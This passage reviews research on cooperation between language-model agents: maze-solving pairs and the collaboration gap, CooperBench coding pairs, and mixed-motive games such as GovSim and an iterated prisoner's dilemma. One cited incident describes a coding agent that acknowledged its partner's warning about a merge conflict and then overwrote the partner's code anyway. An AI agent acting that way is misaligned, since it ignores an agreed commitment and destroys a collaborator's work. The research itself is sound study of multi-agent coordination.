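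The researchers tested 32 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. To separate maze-solving skill from teamwork, they also had each model solve mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. They gave partial credit for unfinished routes:

weighted outcome = (a − b) / a,

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A team that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

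About a third of the models did significantly worse alone when the maze map was given in two halves. When each half went to a separate copy of the model, nearly all did worse than they had alone with both halves. Davidson and colleagues call this second drop the collaboration gap. The strongest model, GPT-5, was almost unaffected. Its copies reached the goal in 97% of mazes, and the few recorded failures came from the grading system misreading their notation. GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone, but its copies reached the goal together in only 1%.

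The collaboration gap compares one agent with two copies of it, so it does not measure how much performance drops with an unfamiliar partner. A cross-play matrix does. This matrix gives the percentage of mazes solved by each pairing of four models from different companies.

| Model that starts the conversation | With Grok 3 mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
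| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 78 | 82 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 64 | 75 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 | 54 | 23 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 23 |

Copies solved 48% of the mazes on average, while mixed pairs solved 57.5%, so the self-play–cross-play gap is −9.5 points. Part of this gap arises because copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, which the grading system could not handle. Without that model, copies average 56% and mixed pairs 61%, so there is still no sign of the collapse seen in Overcooked.

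A strong partner may be making up for a weak one in these averages, which could hide some harm from unfamiliarity. Pairs of equally skilled models give a fairer comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each solved 23% with a copy of itself and 29% together, averaged over which model started. Grok 4 and Grok 3 mini solved 84% and 82% with copies and 85% together. But o3 and GPT-5 mini, both from OpenAI, fell from about 67% with copies to 57% together. With margins of error of up to about 10 points on each score, these results suggest that any general penalty for a different partner is small.

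### Why the maze teams failed

Weak maze-solving skill cannot explain the whole drop, since many models did well alone with the same information. But the solo test was easier in some ways, because a model planned the whole route at once and could review its answer, while a team had to commit to each move as soon as both agents agreed on it. Some of the drop may therefore come from working step by step. Researchers could measure this effect by having a single model solve the maze one irreversible move at a time.

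Poor communication is a better-supported explanation. In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 adopted incompatible conventions within a few messages. The first gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the second read them as column and row. The mistake was not immediately obvious because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order.

Davidson and colleagues also tested communication directly by having the stronger o3 write the opening message, then replacing o3 with a copy of a weaker model. This message substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It set out a clear coordinate system and asked for the missing cells, but could not have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map. The weaker models could evidently use a good notation but seldom established one themselves. Bringing in o3 later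 helped less, perhaps because it tended to imitate the vaguer style already in use. This tendency may also explain why o3 and GPT-4.1 mini together solved 52% of mazes when o3 started and 31% when GPT-4.1 mini did.

An analysis of 53 pairings supports the same conclusion. The researchers scored how thoroughly each pair established common ground, for example by agreeing on the start and goal and sharing their maps. This score had a correlation of 0.69 with the weighted outcome. The correlation is weaker evidence than the experiment with o3, because capable models may be better both at establishing common ground and at the rest of the task.

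Wrong expectations about the partner are harder to isolate. Disagreements arose in about half of the conversations, and the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models. Yet pairs of different models did no worse on average, so some of the disagreements were probably useful. For instance, when Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map, Grok 3 mini challenged it and Gemini corrected the mistake. A copy of Gemini might have been more likely to make the same error.

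The form of the conversation may also have been unfamiliar. Developers train these models mainly to talk with human users, but here a user relayed labeled messages from another agent. Davidson and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because models can be too agreeable with users. They also avoided presenting the conversation as a script, a format probably further from the models' usual input. They did not compare the formats, so the effect on the scores is unknown. Researchers could measure this effect by replacing the partner with a program that always answers correctly and clearly. A model that still failed would have trouble with the format or with its own side of the conversation. Length is unlikely to have caused the failures, because most conversations took 20 to 40 short messages and few failed by reaching the limit.

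### Two programmers with overlapping work

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a more practical task, in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. The benchmark has 652 pairs of features from 12 open-source projects. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy of the code and can message the other at any time. A program then merges the changes, and the pair passes only if both features work. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

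| Model | Tasks passed by one agent | Tasks passed by two agents | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 27% |

All five models date from 2025, and each was paired with a copy of itself. The losses therefore show how hard it is to divide the work, but not whether an unfamiliar partner would make it harder. The benchmark allows mixed pairs, so researchers could test this with the same tasks.

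Poor coding skill affects both columns, because the single agent has to write the same two features as the pair. The pair also has to merge them. Testing each agent's feature before the merge would show how many failures come from faulty code and how many come from merging working code incorrectly.

When Khatua and colleagues banned messages between agents, the pass rate did not change significantly for any model, although messages had reduced merge conflicts for most models. The agents used messages to decide who would edit which lines, but often failed to settle how the finished code should behave. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed the values that their code should use.

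In a small trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each agent adds a feature that has to work. If features succeeded independently, at the per-feature rate implied by the two-agent result, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual drop was larger, which suggests that coordination became harder as the team grew.

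The researchers read 50 failed attempts to look for causes. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. A wrong expectation meant that an agent had been told what its partner was doing but acted as if it hadn't been told. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes one case in which an agent warned that a plan would cause a merge conflict, and its partner acknowledged the warning but overwrote the agent's code anyway. These categories depend on the researchers' interpretation of the conversations, and a single failure could easily fit more than one.

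Unfamiliar input could cause some of the wrong expectations. Khatua and colleagues suggest that models learn to be wary of claims they cannot check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. In CooperBench, an agent cannot see its partner's work and has to rely on what the partner reports. Wariness that is useful with users would then cause failures between agents. Researchers could test this hypothesis by showing each agent its partner's current code alongside the messages. If agents still ignored what the partner had done, distrust of unverifiable claims would not be the explanation.

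### A newer model and a different set-up

In May 2026, the benchmark's project site, CooperBench (2026), reported new results for GPT-5.5 agents that could also share code through Git, a program for tracking and combining changes. Pairs passed 329 of 645 tasks (51%), and single agents passed 362 of 652 (56%). The pairs' success rate was therefore about 8% lower in relative terms, compared with 42% lower for GPT-5. The difference for GPT-5.5 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

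Hammond and colleagues had expected problems of this kind to ease as models became more capable, and both this result and GPT-5's success in the mazes fit that expectation. But the model wasn't the only change from the old set-up, so GPT-5.5 may not account for all of the improvement. The software that ran the agents also seemed to matter. On a subset of 50 tasks, the pass rate fell from 54% for single agents to 50% for pairs with one program, and from 56% to 42% with another.

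Git also introduced a new kind of failure. In 32% of pairs, the agents submitted identical changes. According to the project, this happened because the agents copied each other's work until one of the two features was lost.

Appointing one agent as leader helped. The leader combined its partner's work with its own and tested the result, and these teams passed 61% of tasks, more than single agents did. The roles gave both agents a convention in advance, but the leader could also see all the code, so the improvement may have come from better information. Shared notes also seemed important. In a smaller trial, teams with the full set of tools passed 31 of 50 tasks, while teams without a shared notepad passed 15 of 46.

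GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these experiments, so the results may already be out of date for the strongest models of late 2026. The trend from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 gives some reason to expect a smaller gap in those models.

### Partners with interests of their own

Agents that work for different people will often have partly conflicting goals. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test called GovSim, in which groups of language-model agents shared a resource such as a lake full of fish. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. A collapse could come from greed, poor planning or distrust, so the survival rate alone is weak evidence of how agents handle unfamiliar partners. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues of how well language-model agents generalise in mixed-motive games. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, the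 participants worked from single base models, so the study did not test mixing models from different developers.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, examines whether training with varied partners can produce cooperation. The game is an iterated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, two players who cooperate earn 1 point each, and two who defect earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the other loses 1.

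Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in any single round, whatever the partner does, so it is the best choice against a partner who ignores the player's moves. Against a partner who copies the player's previous move, always defecting earns 2 points once and nothing afterwards, while always cooperating earns 1 point every round. A good player therefore has to work out which kind of partner it has.

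Each agent in the study played half its training games with another learning agent and half with a simple program that had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agent was not told which partner it had. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, but those trained only with another learning agent ended up defecting.

Agents that trained with the same mixture of partners but were told who their partner was also failed to cooperate. Besides meeting many kinds of partner, the agents needed a reason to infer a partner's strategy from its behaviour. Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to mutual pressure. An agent that adapts to its partner can be pushed into cooperating on unfair terms, and in one experiment the exploiting agent earned about 1.25 points per round. When two agents try to exploit each other in this way, each pushes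 the other towards cooperation. In a version of the experiment that trained these stages separately, with a standard learning algorithm, some pairs later returned to defection.

The study used small recurrent networks with 128 units, although VentureBeat described the trained agent as a language model. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could apply the same idea to language models by varying their partners' instructions, fine-tuning or underlying policies, but the study did not test this. The cooperation it reported was between learning agents from the same training pool, so even for the small networks, the next step would be to pair agents from separate runs.
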